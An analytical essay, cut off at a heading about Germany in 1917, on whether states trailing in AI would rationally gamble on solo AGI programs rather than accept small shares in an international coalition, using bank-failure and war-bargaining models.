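# Gambling for Resurrection by States Behind in AI

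## What is gambling for resurrection, and what choice does a state behind in AI face?

An actor gambles for resurrection when it is already losing and takes a risk with poor average prospects because only an unlikely success would save it. Economists applied the phrase to failing banks, and political scientists later applied it to leaders fighting wars they could not win. States that trail in artificial intelligence might reason the same way. Suppose a group of governments sets out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all economically and militarily important mental work, and offers a trailing state a small share of the results. The state can accept, or it can fund a national program that will probably fail but would win everything if it built AGI first.

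No state has yet faced exactly this choice, so applying the idea to AGI coalitions is an inference from other fields. States behind in AI also differ in how far behind they are. One close to the leader could plausibly catch up, while a distant one would need extraordinary luck or effort. An offer that looks generous to the distant state may therefore look insulting to the close one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) illustrates how small a share could be. Its draft treaty, modeled on the intergovernmental satellite organization Intelsat, would give the United States 52% of the equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them, or under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", roughly those that do not train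 frontier models without permission, with half divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, each equal portion would be less than 0.03%. Later joiners could buy the remaining 23%. Votes follow equity, so the United States could make any ordinary decision alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders.

In exchange, members would stop training frontier models outside the project, so a state could not take the share and also run a rival program. Forethought, a research group, presents the scheme as work in progress and expects its specifics to be wrong. The scheme is still useful for estimating the rough size of the shares, which would be a percent or two for a favored ally and far less for nearly everyone else.

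### From failing thrifts to losing wars

The standard example of gambling for resurrection is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loans, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly for housing. A surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices (Romer and Weingast 1991, *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*), and in 1981 about 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money. Regulators liquidated or merged only some of the worst cases. Many other insolvent thrifts, which the economist Edward Kane called zombies, stayed open, and a 1982 law let thrifts hold a wider range of assets.

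The owners of an insolvent thrift can gain from a gamble that loses money on average. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and holds assets worth $95 million. If the owners do nothing, they get nothing and the government's deposit insurer eventually pays $5 million. Suppose they instead put everything into a property scheme with a 10% chance of turning the $95 million into $200 million and a 90% chance of leaving only $70 million. The scheme yields $83 million on average, a loss of $12 million. But it is worth $10 million to the owners, because they have a 10% chance of collecting $100 million and nothing more to lose. The insurer's expected payment rises from $5 million to $27 million.

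Depositors would normally pull their money out of a thrift that did this, but insured depositors had no reason to. The Minneapolis Fed's *The S&L Crisis* describes the resulting incentive as an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take more risk than they otherwise would. Late in 1985 the chief regulator told Congress that the insurance fund needed another $14–15 billion. When Congress passed legislation nearly two years later, estimates of the shortfall had reached $50 billion, and by 1989 they had reached $200 billion. Romer and Weingast think gambling for resurrection may account for much of that growth, though they blame Congress for letting it go on. The Chicago Fed's *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* reports that the insurer and its successor recognized losses of over $125 billion from 1980 to early 1992.

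The incentive to gamble was real, but Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) found in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that troubled banks mostly do not act on it. They followed US commercial banks (not thrifts) through 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and picked out those in the bottom tenth on two measures, equity relative to assets and the capacity to absorb losses. Over the next year these banks cut dividends, shrank their lending and raised new equity. Their equity ratios rose by about 0.80 percentage points in the earlier period and 0.55 in the later one, while bad loans and the volatility of earnings fell. Ben-David and colleagues list several possible reasons, including managers' reputations, the threat of runs, intervention by regulators and the value of the business itself. The later version of the study, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), also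 finds that the temptation to gamble does not dominate on average.

Most of the distressed commercial banks, though, were weak but still viable. Landing in the bottom group raised a bank's chance of failing within three years by 18 or 19 percentage points, so about four in five still had a future to protect. The owners of the zombie thrifts had already lost everything they could lose. A state that trails in AI may be much more like a weak bank than a zombie thrift.

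The phrase entered the study of war through *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994), which describes a leader who continues a failing war that a well-informed public would end, because the leader would lose office by stopping. The leader is in the position of the thrift's owner, and the country is in the position of the insurer. *War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) links the behavior to mixed regimes, which are neither democratic nor fully autocratic. The term is still used, as in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith 2025), which applies it to democratic leaders who start disputes when their risk of removal rises. In all this work the gambler is a person or a ruling group, so saying that a *state* gambles is a simplification.

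### The terms of the choice

Variance is how widely the possible outcomes of a choice are spread around their average. A guaranteed $10 billion has no variance, while a coin toss between nothing and $20 billion has the same average but high variance. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) treat an accepted war settlement as having zero variance and continued fighting as having high variance.

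A state's risk attitude is its preference between those two offers. A risk-averse state takes the sure $10 billion, a risk-neutral state is indifferent, and a risk-seeking state chooses the coin toss. These attitudes need not be fixed. In Goemans and Fey's model, the same leader seeks risk when the expected outcome would mean removal from office and avoids it when the job is safe.

A state's outside option is what it can expect if it refuses to join the coalition or leaves it. Under Forethought's draft, a country that declines to join but trains no frontier models would still get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a small share of equity. A country that declines and trains frontier models anyway would lose all three. A state that runs a solo program, meaning its own attempt to build AGI outside any joint project, would therefore give up that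 access as well as the money it spends. The failure payoff is what the state still gets if its attempt fails, such as cheap medicines that the winner's AI discovers and the winner sells abroad.

States that are behind can also use their outside options to bargain. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI", a rival program run by other democracies, among the threats that could persuade the United States to share. This makes national AI programs harder to interpret, because a government may start one to get a better offer, with no intention of winning.

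A commitment problem exists when a deal fails because nobody can trust a party to keep its promise once its power or interests change. For example, the United States could seize full control of the data centers after the joint project has produced AGI. To guard against this, Forethought's draft would give kill switches to the leaders of every founding country and split the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) among the founders. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights.

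If such safeguards fail, the "guaranteed" share is a gamble too. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes this point about middle powers that side with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy it calls the "Vassal's Wager". The patron has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war on the way. Even then, the ally would have no recourse against whatever the patron chose to do. A coalition with real vetoes would presumably be safer than an alliance with a single patron, but a state comparing its options should still discount the share by the chance that the promise is broken, just as it discounts the solo program by the chance of failure.

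### Three bets that look alike

A trailing country can have different reasons for spending heavily on AI, and only some of them justify calling it desperate, as observers may do. We can compare three national programs with the coalition share, which is again a sure $10 billion.

- A program with a 10% chance of $200 billion is worth $20 billion on average. A risk-neutral state prefers it to the share, and so might a mildly cautious one. This is a long shot but a good investment, and plenty of ordinary research spending looks like this.
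- A program with a 5% chance of $100 billion is worth only $5 billion on average. A state might still choose it if $10 billion would leave it as doomed as nothing would, and only something near $100 billion would keep it independent. Here the state is buying the spread itself. This is gambling for resurrection in the strict sense.
- A program with a 15% chance of $100 billion and an 85% chance of doing $20 billion of damage to other countries is worth minus $2 billion to the world and $15 billion to the state that runs it. No taste for danger is necessary, since someone else bears the loss.

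In Goemans and Fey's model, leaders choose among gambles with the same average payoff, so any leader who gambles does so purely for the variance. Goemans and Fey expect the result to carry over to gambles that lose on average. The thrift owners, by contrast, wanted to shift losses to their insurer, so they would have taken the property scheme even if they had been risk-neutral.

Loss-shifting is an imperfect fit for AGI. Like the thrift, a government that skips safety work puts others at risk, in this case everybody. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control over a superintelligent system as harming both the developer and its rival. A country could not escape that harm the way a thrift's owners could walk away from its losses. Its leaders might still discount a catastrophe, though, if they thought it unlikely or expected it after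 they left office.

Pre-emption in AI races can also look like gambling for resurrection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which states race to deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it, because letting the rival go first would be worse. Two perfectly matched states could do this, with neither trying to rescue a losing position. Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to gambling for resurrection because it has a Frontrunner and a Laggard, but its states choose between racing and pausing. Neither paper includes a coalition share as an option.

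### What a high-variance AI strategy could consist of

Goemans and Fey distinguish two ways in which wartime leaders create risk, both of which have counterparts in AI. A general can make a known trade-off by leaving one part of the front thinly defended to mass soldiers for a breakthrough elsewhere. A government can also try something new whose effects nobody can calculate well.

A crash build-up of computing power resembles the stripped front because the state concentrates money, electricity and engineers on one goal and accepts weakness everywhere else. In an interview presented by Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. A single country would have to find that sum alone or make do with less. Of all the possible gambles, this one probably has the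 best payoff if it fails, because data centers and trained staff keep some value even if the program finishes second.

Spending on this scale doesn't show desperation by itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like program to acquire AGI in 2024, even though the US was the leading country. They also judge that China, the obvious candidate for a desperate sprint, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

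A state behind in AI might bet on an unproven technical approach. For example, if it cannot match the leader's supply of chips, it might back a design that needs fewer of them. This would cost less than a crash build-up, so states further behind could afford it. Most such bets would fail, and a successful one would help only if the leader could not quickly copy it.

A state that skips safety testing moves faster but raises the chance of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and gains ground on a rival that pauses. They think this trade is particularly tempting for a laggard trying to close the gap. But if a state considers loss of control bad enough, racing becomes what they call a "suicide mission" for the laggard. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials might still accept a large risk of losing control if they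 found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

Sabotage holds the leader back instead of speeding up the state behind. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that a trailing superpower would probably attack the leader's research program once the leader's progress was predictable or visible enough to make clear that waiting favored the leader, and that a highly destructive war would follow. Smaller states have milder options. Forethought lists cyberattacks among the threats that some countries could make against an American solo project. Sabotage doesn't require an AGI program, so even states with no hope of building one can take this gamble.

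## When is a long shot worth more than a guaranteed share?

A state behind in AI can compare the coalition's offer with a program of its own by putting numbers on five things. Set the whole prize, meaning everything the first to build AGI stands to gain, at 1. Then:

- *s* is the coalition share.
- *q* is the chance that the coalition builds AGI first.
- *p* is the chance that the solo program does.
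- *L* is the failure payoff, which the state also gets if it joins a coalition that fails.
- *c* is the cost of the solo program.

A member gets *s* if the coalition succeeds and *L* if it doesn't. A solo program wins the whole prize with probability *p*, gets *L* otherwise and costs *c* either way. A risk-neutral state therefore joins if

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*L* > *p* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

(A state that doubts the coalition's promise can use a lower *q*.)

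Suppose the coalition offers a 10% share and has a 40% chance of success, while the solo program has a 5% chance and costs 0.02. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If losers get nothing, joining is worth 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 and going solo is worth 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the state joins.

Cost determines which option is better here, because a solo program would be worth 0.05 if it were free. If the program costs the $500 billion that Leicht estimated for a group of democracies, then *c* = 0.02 implies a prize of $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. If the prize were twice as large, *c* would fall to 0.01 and the two options would be worth the same. The program's cost should therefore deter a government less if it expects more from AGI.

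The size of the share matters just as much, and 10% is a generous assumption, since the favored allies in Forethought's draft treaty would average under 2%. At 2%, joining is worth only 0.008, and a solo program with a 3% chance of success would be worth more.

*Compound Attrition Games* (2026), a general model of rival coalitions, suggests that a fair share is proportional to a member's contribution. In the model, a coalition's chance of winning is its power divided by the total power of all coalitions, and the losers get nothing. Suppose a state has 5 of the world's 100 units of AI power and belongs to a coalition with 40. Its proportional share would be 12.5% of the coalition's winnings. Since the coalition has a 40% chance of winning, the state can expect 5% of the prize on average, the same as if it competed alone. So, costs aside, a risk-neutral state gains nothing by leaving a coalition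 that pays its members in proportion to what they bring. But the formula probably overstates small programs' chances, since a country with 5% of the world's AI power may have much less than a 5% chance of finishing first.

### Spillovers and free-riding

Now suppose spillovers from the winner give losers 0.05. Joining is worth 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. Going solo is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.0775, so the state leaves.

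The state's chances, costs and attitude to risk are unchanged. Both options have improved, but the solo program has improved more because it yields the failure payoff 95% of the time, compared with 60% for the coalition. With these numbers, the state switches to the solo program once *L* passes about 0.029.

| Failure payoff | Join | Go solo | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |
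| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.0775 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The state that leaves is free-riding, which means benefiting from what others produce without helping to produce it. Of the 0.0775 it expects, 0.0475 comes from somebody else's success. It is risk-neutral and has picked the option with the higher average payoff, so it isn't gambling for resurrection.

A free-rider and a gambler can look the same from outside, since both turn down the coalition and fund a national program. But they respond in opposite ways to the failure payoff. Better spillovers raise that payoff, which gives a free-rider more reason to turn down the coalition and a gambler less. A government that rejects a coalition while expecting to do fairly well even if it loses is probably not gambling for resurrection.

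For a state far behind, free-riding usually means building nothing. With a 1% chance of winning, a program that costs 0.02 isn't worth running, whatever the failure payoff is. Such a state should join if the share exceeds the failure payoff, and otherwise wait.

The reversal also depends on what the share includes. The example keeps the share at 0.10 while the failure payoff rises to 0.05, so outsiders get half of what the coalition offers without joining. If members received the spillovers on top of their 0.10, joining would be worth 0.09 and the state would stay. A coalition could also withhold spillovers from states that run rival programs, as it would under Forethought's draft. In the example, lowering the solo state's failure payoff from 0.05 to 0.042 is enough to make joining the better choice again.

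### How caution changes the choice

We can isolate the effect of risk attitude by assuming that the coalition is certain to succeed, the solo program is free and failure is worth nothing (*q* = 1, *c* = 0, *L* = 0). The state then chooses between a guaranteed 0.10 and a probability *p* of getting 1. A risk-neutral state refuses the share when *p* exceeds 10%.

Economists represent caution with a utility function, a rule for how much the state values each outcome, in which each extra gain adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the outcome, for example, a sure 0.10 has a utility of √0.10, or about 0.32, and the gamble has a utility of *p* × √1, or *p*. A state this cautious would refuse the share only if it believed its program had a better than 32% chance of success, and few states that are behind could believe that.

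This exaggerates how cautious a rich country would be, because it assumes the state has nothing but the share. If the state also had assets worth 0.5 that it would keep in any case, it would give up the share for a long shot with about a 13% chance of winning, which is still a higher chance than a risk-neutral state would require.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used similar arithmetic to ask why wars happen. Two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each side at least $31. In our first example, the solo program was worth 0.03, so a risk-neutral state should accept any certain share above 0.03, and a more cautious one might settle for less.

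Fearon's result needs three assumptions, and each suggests a way in which a bargain over AGI could fail:

1. *There is a true probability of winning that both sides could in principle agree on.* If both players feel certain of victory, each demands $80 of the $100 and there is no deal. A state that puts its chance at 15% when the truth is 5% would likewise reject a fair offer. This would be a mistake and not desperation, although people's tendency to give small chances too much weight could make it a common one.
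2. *Neither side seeks risk.* If the utility of an outcome were its square, the state would give up a sure 0.10 for anything better than a 1% chance of the whole prize. Fearon compares leaders like this to compulsive gamblers and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.
3. *The sides can divide the prize as finely as they like.* Fearon thinks most issues allow this, because states can add money or link one dispute to another.

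A taste for risk is therefore a weak basis for predicting that states behind in AI will gamble. The prediction needs a reason why an ordinary, cautious government would act as if it liked risk.

### The threshold argument

Suppose that any outcome below 0.20 means the loss of sovereignty. The country could no longer defend itself or refuse the winner's demands, and its government regards this as no better than getting nothing. The sure share of 0.10 is then worth zero to the government, while a solo program with any chance of success is worth something. The state therefore prefers a solo program with a one-in-a-thousand chance, even though the program's average return is a hundredth of the sure share.

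Gambling for resurrection in the strict sense depends on this threshold. Without it, a state with a 5% chance of winning takes the guaranteed 10% share, whether it is risk-neutral or cautious. With it, the state gives up half of its expected return to keep a chance of winning. Its leaders can make this choice without enjoying danger, misjudging their chances, or having private reasons to gamble at the country's expense.

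Biologists developed the idea to explain how animals look for food. A small bird in winter has to eat enough to survive the night. If the reliable feeding spot offers too little, the bird should try the unreliable one. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, apply the same reasoning to people whose basic needs are at stake. In their model, utility is nearly flat far below a threshold, rises steeply around it and then climbs more gently. People below the threshold take risks because they have little to lose, while people just above it avoid risks because they have a lot to lose. A person's underlying taste for risk stays the same in the model, so changes in their behaviour come from their position relative to the threshold.

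A small change in the offer can therefore make the same state reckless or very careful. It takes any gamble when offered 0.19, but an offer of 0.20 secures its sovereignty, and if that is all it cares about, it has no reason to gamble.

The coalition could offer one state 0.20, but it can't do this for many, because a prize of 1 contains only five such shares. If the United States keeps 52%, as in Forethought's draft, there is enough left for two. With many members, a threshold therefore makes the prize hard to divide in the way Fearon thought rare. He mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, and in theory a coalition could do the same by replacing the sure 0.10 with a 50% chance of 0.20. The coalition would give up the same share on average, and the threatened state should prefer this to a solo program with a 5% chance of success. No parliament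 is likely to ratify such a lottery, but it shows that a state below the threshold wants a chance of reaching it, and that a national program is only one way to get that chance.

### Is there really a cliff?

The belief in a cliff rests on the idea that a country without frontier AI would be at the mercy of countries that have it. In Reed's interview, Leicht warns that a dominant power might want another country's land, a military base or some resource, and that a country with no economic leverage could do very little about it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further, arguing that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until the laggards "suffer a total loss".

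Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt this. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon expects this to remain true in a world with AGI. An attacker would have to be confident of destroying or blocking every weapon in a single operation that it could never properly test. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a state from smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

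If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has secured the most basic part of its sovereignty and doesn't need a share of AGI to protect it. This applies to some of the most important states behind in AI, including China, Russia, Britain and France, but not to Japan, Germany or South Korea, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also protect only vital interests, so a state that has them could still lose much of its freedom in trade or diplomacy.

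Others are less confident that deterrence would hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI could locate hidden missiles and submarines, which would make a disarming strike more feasible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI can matter more than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent would still expect a sharp loss from staying behind.

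For states without nuclear weapons, the share needed to keep their sovereignty depends heavily on how the winner behaves. In a newsletter post on middle powers, Forethought considers a future in which the United States produces 99% of world output. Other countries would matter little economically, but if the winning AI reliably refused to attack or coerce them, their citizens could still be very rich and free. A country might then keep its sovereignty with a share far below 0.20, though even 0.20 might not be enough if the winner were hostile.

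Sovereignty may also come in degrees. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends four ways for such countries to gain more control over AI: specializing in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling sovereignty with others, or hedging between suppliers. All four make sense only if partial control is worth having. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But the Emirates had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with, and their deal concerns today's AI, so it is weak evidence about how a winner would treat a dependent country after AGI.

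A gradual loss of sovereignty would change the calculation a lot. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, which uses the threshold model to explain crime, quotes a description of poverty in Southeast Asia that uses the term "danger zone" instead of "level". Suppose the state's danger zone runs from 0.15 to 0.25, and the value of the outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 across it. The share of 0.10 is still worthless, and any gamble still beats it. But if the zone runs from 0.05 to 0.35, the share is worth a sixth of full sovereignty, and the state refuses it only if its program has a better than 17% chance of success. That is more than a risk-neutral state would require. However much the state values sovereignty, the long shot is worth more only if accepting the share means losing nearly all of it and there is almost no way to keep it except by winning.

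A state's other assets count too. A nuclear deterrent or factories that make essential chip equipment, for example, might be worth another 0.10, which together with the share might lift the state over the line. The countries most likely to receive a serious offer have assets like these, so they may be the least desperate.

Leaders may not know where the threshold is. De Courson and colleagues surveyed 472 French and British adults and found the predicted pattern of risk-taking when they measured how insecure people felt, but not when they compared people's income with their unavoidable costs. If governments are at all similar, the fear of losing sovereignty could lead them to gamble whether or not the threat is real.

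### Is the prize really winner-take-all?

Race models often assume that the winner takes everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a term for the second mover's market share but predicts that it will be about zero. Roussel and colleagues vary the size of the winner's advantage, *W*. The winner gets 1 and a loser who avoids catastrophe gets 1 − *W*, so the winner takes everything when *W* is 1. They also try *W* = 0.7, which leaves the loser with 0.3. Our state would then be above its 0.20 threshold even if it lost, so it would no longer have the desperate motive to gamble.

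In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely fast jump in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a lead may be decisive only if it is large. AI at capability level 30 might overwhelm rivals at level 15 but not rivals just behind it. Large leads are also hard to keep, because followers can train on a leader's outputs or steal its model weights. They place today's AI companies at around level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

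These leaks help a loser, but they would also hurt a state whose long shot succeeded. A country that had narrowly beaten stronger rivals would be an obvious target for theft and sabotage, and might struggle to keep what it had won. If a narrow win were worth 0.5 instead of 1, the solo program in our first example would be worth 0.005 instead of 0.03. This would matter much less to a desperate state, because 0.5 is still well above the threshold.

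*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates the possible economic effects of an early lead in AI. Its leading and following economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months, drew the other inputs at random from wide ranges and ran each simulation for 20 years. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment adjusted, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap widened more slowly, and the leader was about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

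These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Some inputs have almost no evidence behind them, such as the productivity of an AGI worker, which varies between 1 and 16 times that of a human. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it. Still, the simulations show that the consequences of losing could vary widely. In a world of two economies, the follower gets about 1% of all income if the leader's income is a hundred times larger, but 43% if it is 30% larger. A government that expects the smaller gap has no reason to gamble for resurrection.

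Even a hundredfold gap need not make the follower poor. If its economy grew by 2% a year, it would be almost 50% richer after 20 years. Whether falling behind was still disastrous would depend, again, on what the leader did with its power.

The threshold argument also has an internal tension, because a steep cliff requires an early lead to grow quickly into dominance, which leaves a trailing state very little room to catch up. About 96% of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps involved self-reinforcing technological leads. So in most worlds where a state has the best reason to gamble, the gamble is almost hopeless. The claim that any positive chance is enough still holds there, but a finance ministry is unlikely to fund a one-in-a-million chance.

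### Is failure no worse than a small share?

The simple threshold argument assumes that a share of 0.10 is as bad as a share of 0, which is hard to believe. A tenth of the benefits of AGI could pay for a lot of medicine and pensions, even in a country that had lost its independence.

The guaranteed share regains its value if the state cares about both wealth and sovereignty. Suppose sovereignty is worth an extra amount *B*, which the state gets only if it ends up with at least 0.20. The guaranteed share is then worth 0.10 and winning is worth 1 + *B*, so the state gambles if *p*(1 + *B*) > 0.10. With a 5% chance of winning, *B* must be greater than 1, which means the state must value its sovereignty more than everything else AGI could bring it. If it values sovereignty four times as much as everything else, it will gamble on any chance above 2%.

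Failure could also be worse than nothing, because a state that ran a solo program could become a target as well as lose access to trade in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in an AGI race to consider sabotage and even missile strikes against a rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a failed program brought punishment worth 0.20. The state that valued independence at four times the prize would then need about a 5.8% chance of success instead of 2%. Rivals have little reason to attack a hopeless program, though, so the danger probably grows with the chance of success.

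An AI catastrophe would be worse still. Roussel and colleagues attach a 15% risk of catastrophe to a win by racing. If the harm from a catastrophe is *C* times the value of the prize, the win is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* times the prize, which is negative once *C* exceeds about 5.7. A government that thinks losing control would be that bad should not want to win by racing, unless it expects whoever would win instead to be just as careless or considers a rival's victory nearly as bad.

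### Later offers and other uses of the money

So far the choice has been final, but a state whose program fails might get another chance to join. In the first example, where losers got nothing, joining was worth 0.04 and going solo was worth 0.03. If the coalition kept its original offer open, the state could try alone first and join if that failed, which would be worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.068. A coalition that never withdraws its offer therefore gives states a reason to try alone first.

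The second offer might be better, because a failed program can still show that the state has talent, computing power or the ability to cause trouble. If failure gave the state an 18% chance of a 15% share, going solo would be slightly better than joining at once. A threatened state would find this less attractive, since 15% is still below its threshold.

But the second offer might well be worse. The United States will need its partners less as it pulls ahead, and Forethought's post on middle powers warns that their leverage will shrink the longer they wait. The post agrees that they need a credible alternative to depending on America, but it recommends being willing to turn to China and advises against developing their own frontier AI, because catching up looks very hard. A program with no real prospect of success is a poor threat. On timing, Sytsma likewise finds that a follower gains much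 more by acting while the economic gap is small.

Roussel and colleagues also point out that a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence later. If finishing second were enough to preserve its sovereignty, the state's chance of remaining sovereign would be higher than its chance of winning. The threshold argument would then favor a solo program mainly because the state could keep its sovereignty without winning.

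The state also has to count what else it could do with the money. The true cost of a program is the value of the best alternative use, which may be greater than the sum spent. When the failure payoff was 0.05, leaving was better than joining by only 0.0075. If the 0.02 spent on the program could have produced 0.028 in some other use, joining would be the better choice.

Forethought suggests several other uses, including data centers that host foreign companies' models in return for guaranteed access, factories and robots that become more valuable as AI improves, and stakes in the leading AI companies. It also suggests that countries with nuclear weapons keep a force that could survive a first strike. Most of these would be useful no matter who built AGI. For a state that fears for its sovereignty, they could also be a more reliable way to cross the threshold than a 5% chance of winning the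 race.

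## Why would leaders gamble when their country loses on average?

The threshold argument depends on a country losing nearly everything if it falls short. A leader can face such a threshold even when the country doesn't, because a leader either keeps office or loses it. A peace that gives up a tenth of a country's territory is a limited loss for the country, but if it also guarantees the leader's removal, it may be no better for the leader than total defeat. Such a leader might prefer a gamble that most citizens would refuse.

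### Judging leaders by results

Downs and Rocke trace the problem to citizens' lack of information. A head of state knows much more than the public about a foreign war, so when the war goes badly, citizens can't tell whether the leader made a foolish decision or a sensible one that failed, and they have to judge the leader by the result.

Suppose a leader privately knows that a war has a 10% chance of success and that another year of fighting will kill 50,000 people. Citizens with the same information would end the war. But they will remove any leader who ends it without winning, so the leader can stay in office only by fighting on, which has a 10% chance of working. The extra deaths don't change this calculation, because the penalty for failure is removal however many people die.

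Citizens could avoid the problem by forgiving leaders who admit failure and make peace. But forgiveness would also protect reckless leaders, who could start a war and withdraw without being punished if it went badly. Downs and Rocke conclude that the threat of removal deters adventurous leaders but also makes unsuccessful ones gamble for resurrection. Citizens who carry out the threat will sometimes remove a capable leader who made the best possible decision but was unlucky.

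If this is the whole explanation, better information should reduce the gambling. A legislature with access to the intelligence reports could keep a leader who stopped a hopeless war and remove one who continued it.

### When everyone knows the odds

Goemans and Fey show that leaders can have a reason to gamble even if nobody hides anything. Their model uses three quantities:

- *n* is the size of the selectorate, the group whose support keeps the leader in power. It could be an electorate or a few hundred officers and party officials.
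- *x* is the outcome for the leader's country, from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best).
- *s*(*x*) is the probability that any one member of the selectorate supports the leader after outcome *x*.

The leader stays if at least half of the selectorate supports them, and the chance of this is about

Φ[√*n*(*s*(*x*) − ½)]

Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. *s*(*x*) − ½ is the gap between expected support and the half that the leader needs. The formula multiplies this gap by √*n* because the support of a larger group strays less from its expected level, so in a large group even a small shortfall makes a majority unlikely.

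Take *n* = 200 and *s*(*x*) = *x*, so that an outcome of 0.4 gives each member a 40% chance of supporting the leader. A certain outcome of 0.4 then keeps the leader in office with probability Φ(−1.41), or about 8%. Now compare an even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6, which has the same average. The leader has practically no chance after 0.2 but a 92% chance after 0.6, which makes about 46% overall. The country is no better off on average, and the leader's prospects have improved almost sixfold. (The formula is a rough approximation. An exact calculation for 200 independent supporters gives under 1% for the certain outcome and about 50% for the gamble, so the incentive is stronger still.)

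The leader's chance of survival, plotted against *x*, is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Low on the curve, an improvement helps the leader more than an equal setback hurts, so the leader seeks risk. High on the curve, the opposite is true. For example, a leader who can count on an outcome of 0.6 would turn down an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.9. The gamble's average of 0.65 is better for the country, but taking it would cut the leader's chance of survival from 92% to 54%. Goemans and Fey use the curve to answer Fearon's doubt that many leaders are risk-seekers, because on this curve even an ordinary leader seeks risk when losing.

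The model also implies that a losing leader prefers a good chance of moderate success to a small chance of complete victory. If the leader expecting 0.4 could choose any gamble with that average, the best would be roughly a 65% chance of 0.615 and a 35% chance of 0, which raises the chance of survival to about 62%. The leader aims for just enough success to stay in office and accepts the risk of total disaster, because disaster is hardly worse for the leader than 0.4 was. A 5% chance of complete victory and a 95% chance of about 0.37 also averages 0.4, but it raises the chance of survival by less than five percentage points. A losing leader should therefore choose such a long shot only when nothing with better odds is available. A state far behind in AI could well be in that position, but one close behind probably has better gambles.

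In this model, a leader and their own supporters face a commitment problem. Citizens would do better if they could credibly promise to keep a leader who accepts a poor settlement. But once the leader has signed it, they have no reason to honor the promise, and the leader knows this. Informing the citizens wouldn't help, since they already know everything.

The winning side could still prevent the gamble by offering better terms, but whether it does depends on how much each leader needs. Suppose the winning leader needs half of whatever is in dispute to have an even chance of survival. If the losing leader needs two thirds, no division can satisfy both, and the winner prefers to let the loser gamble. If the loser needs only 40%, a deal is possible. Goemans and Fey prove a general version for large selectorates. When the loser would otherwise gamble, the two sides fail to settle if the outcome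 matters more to the loser's supporters than to the winner's.

### Germany's decision of January 1917

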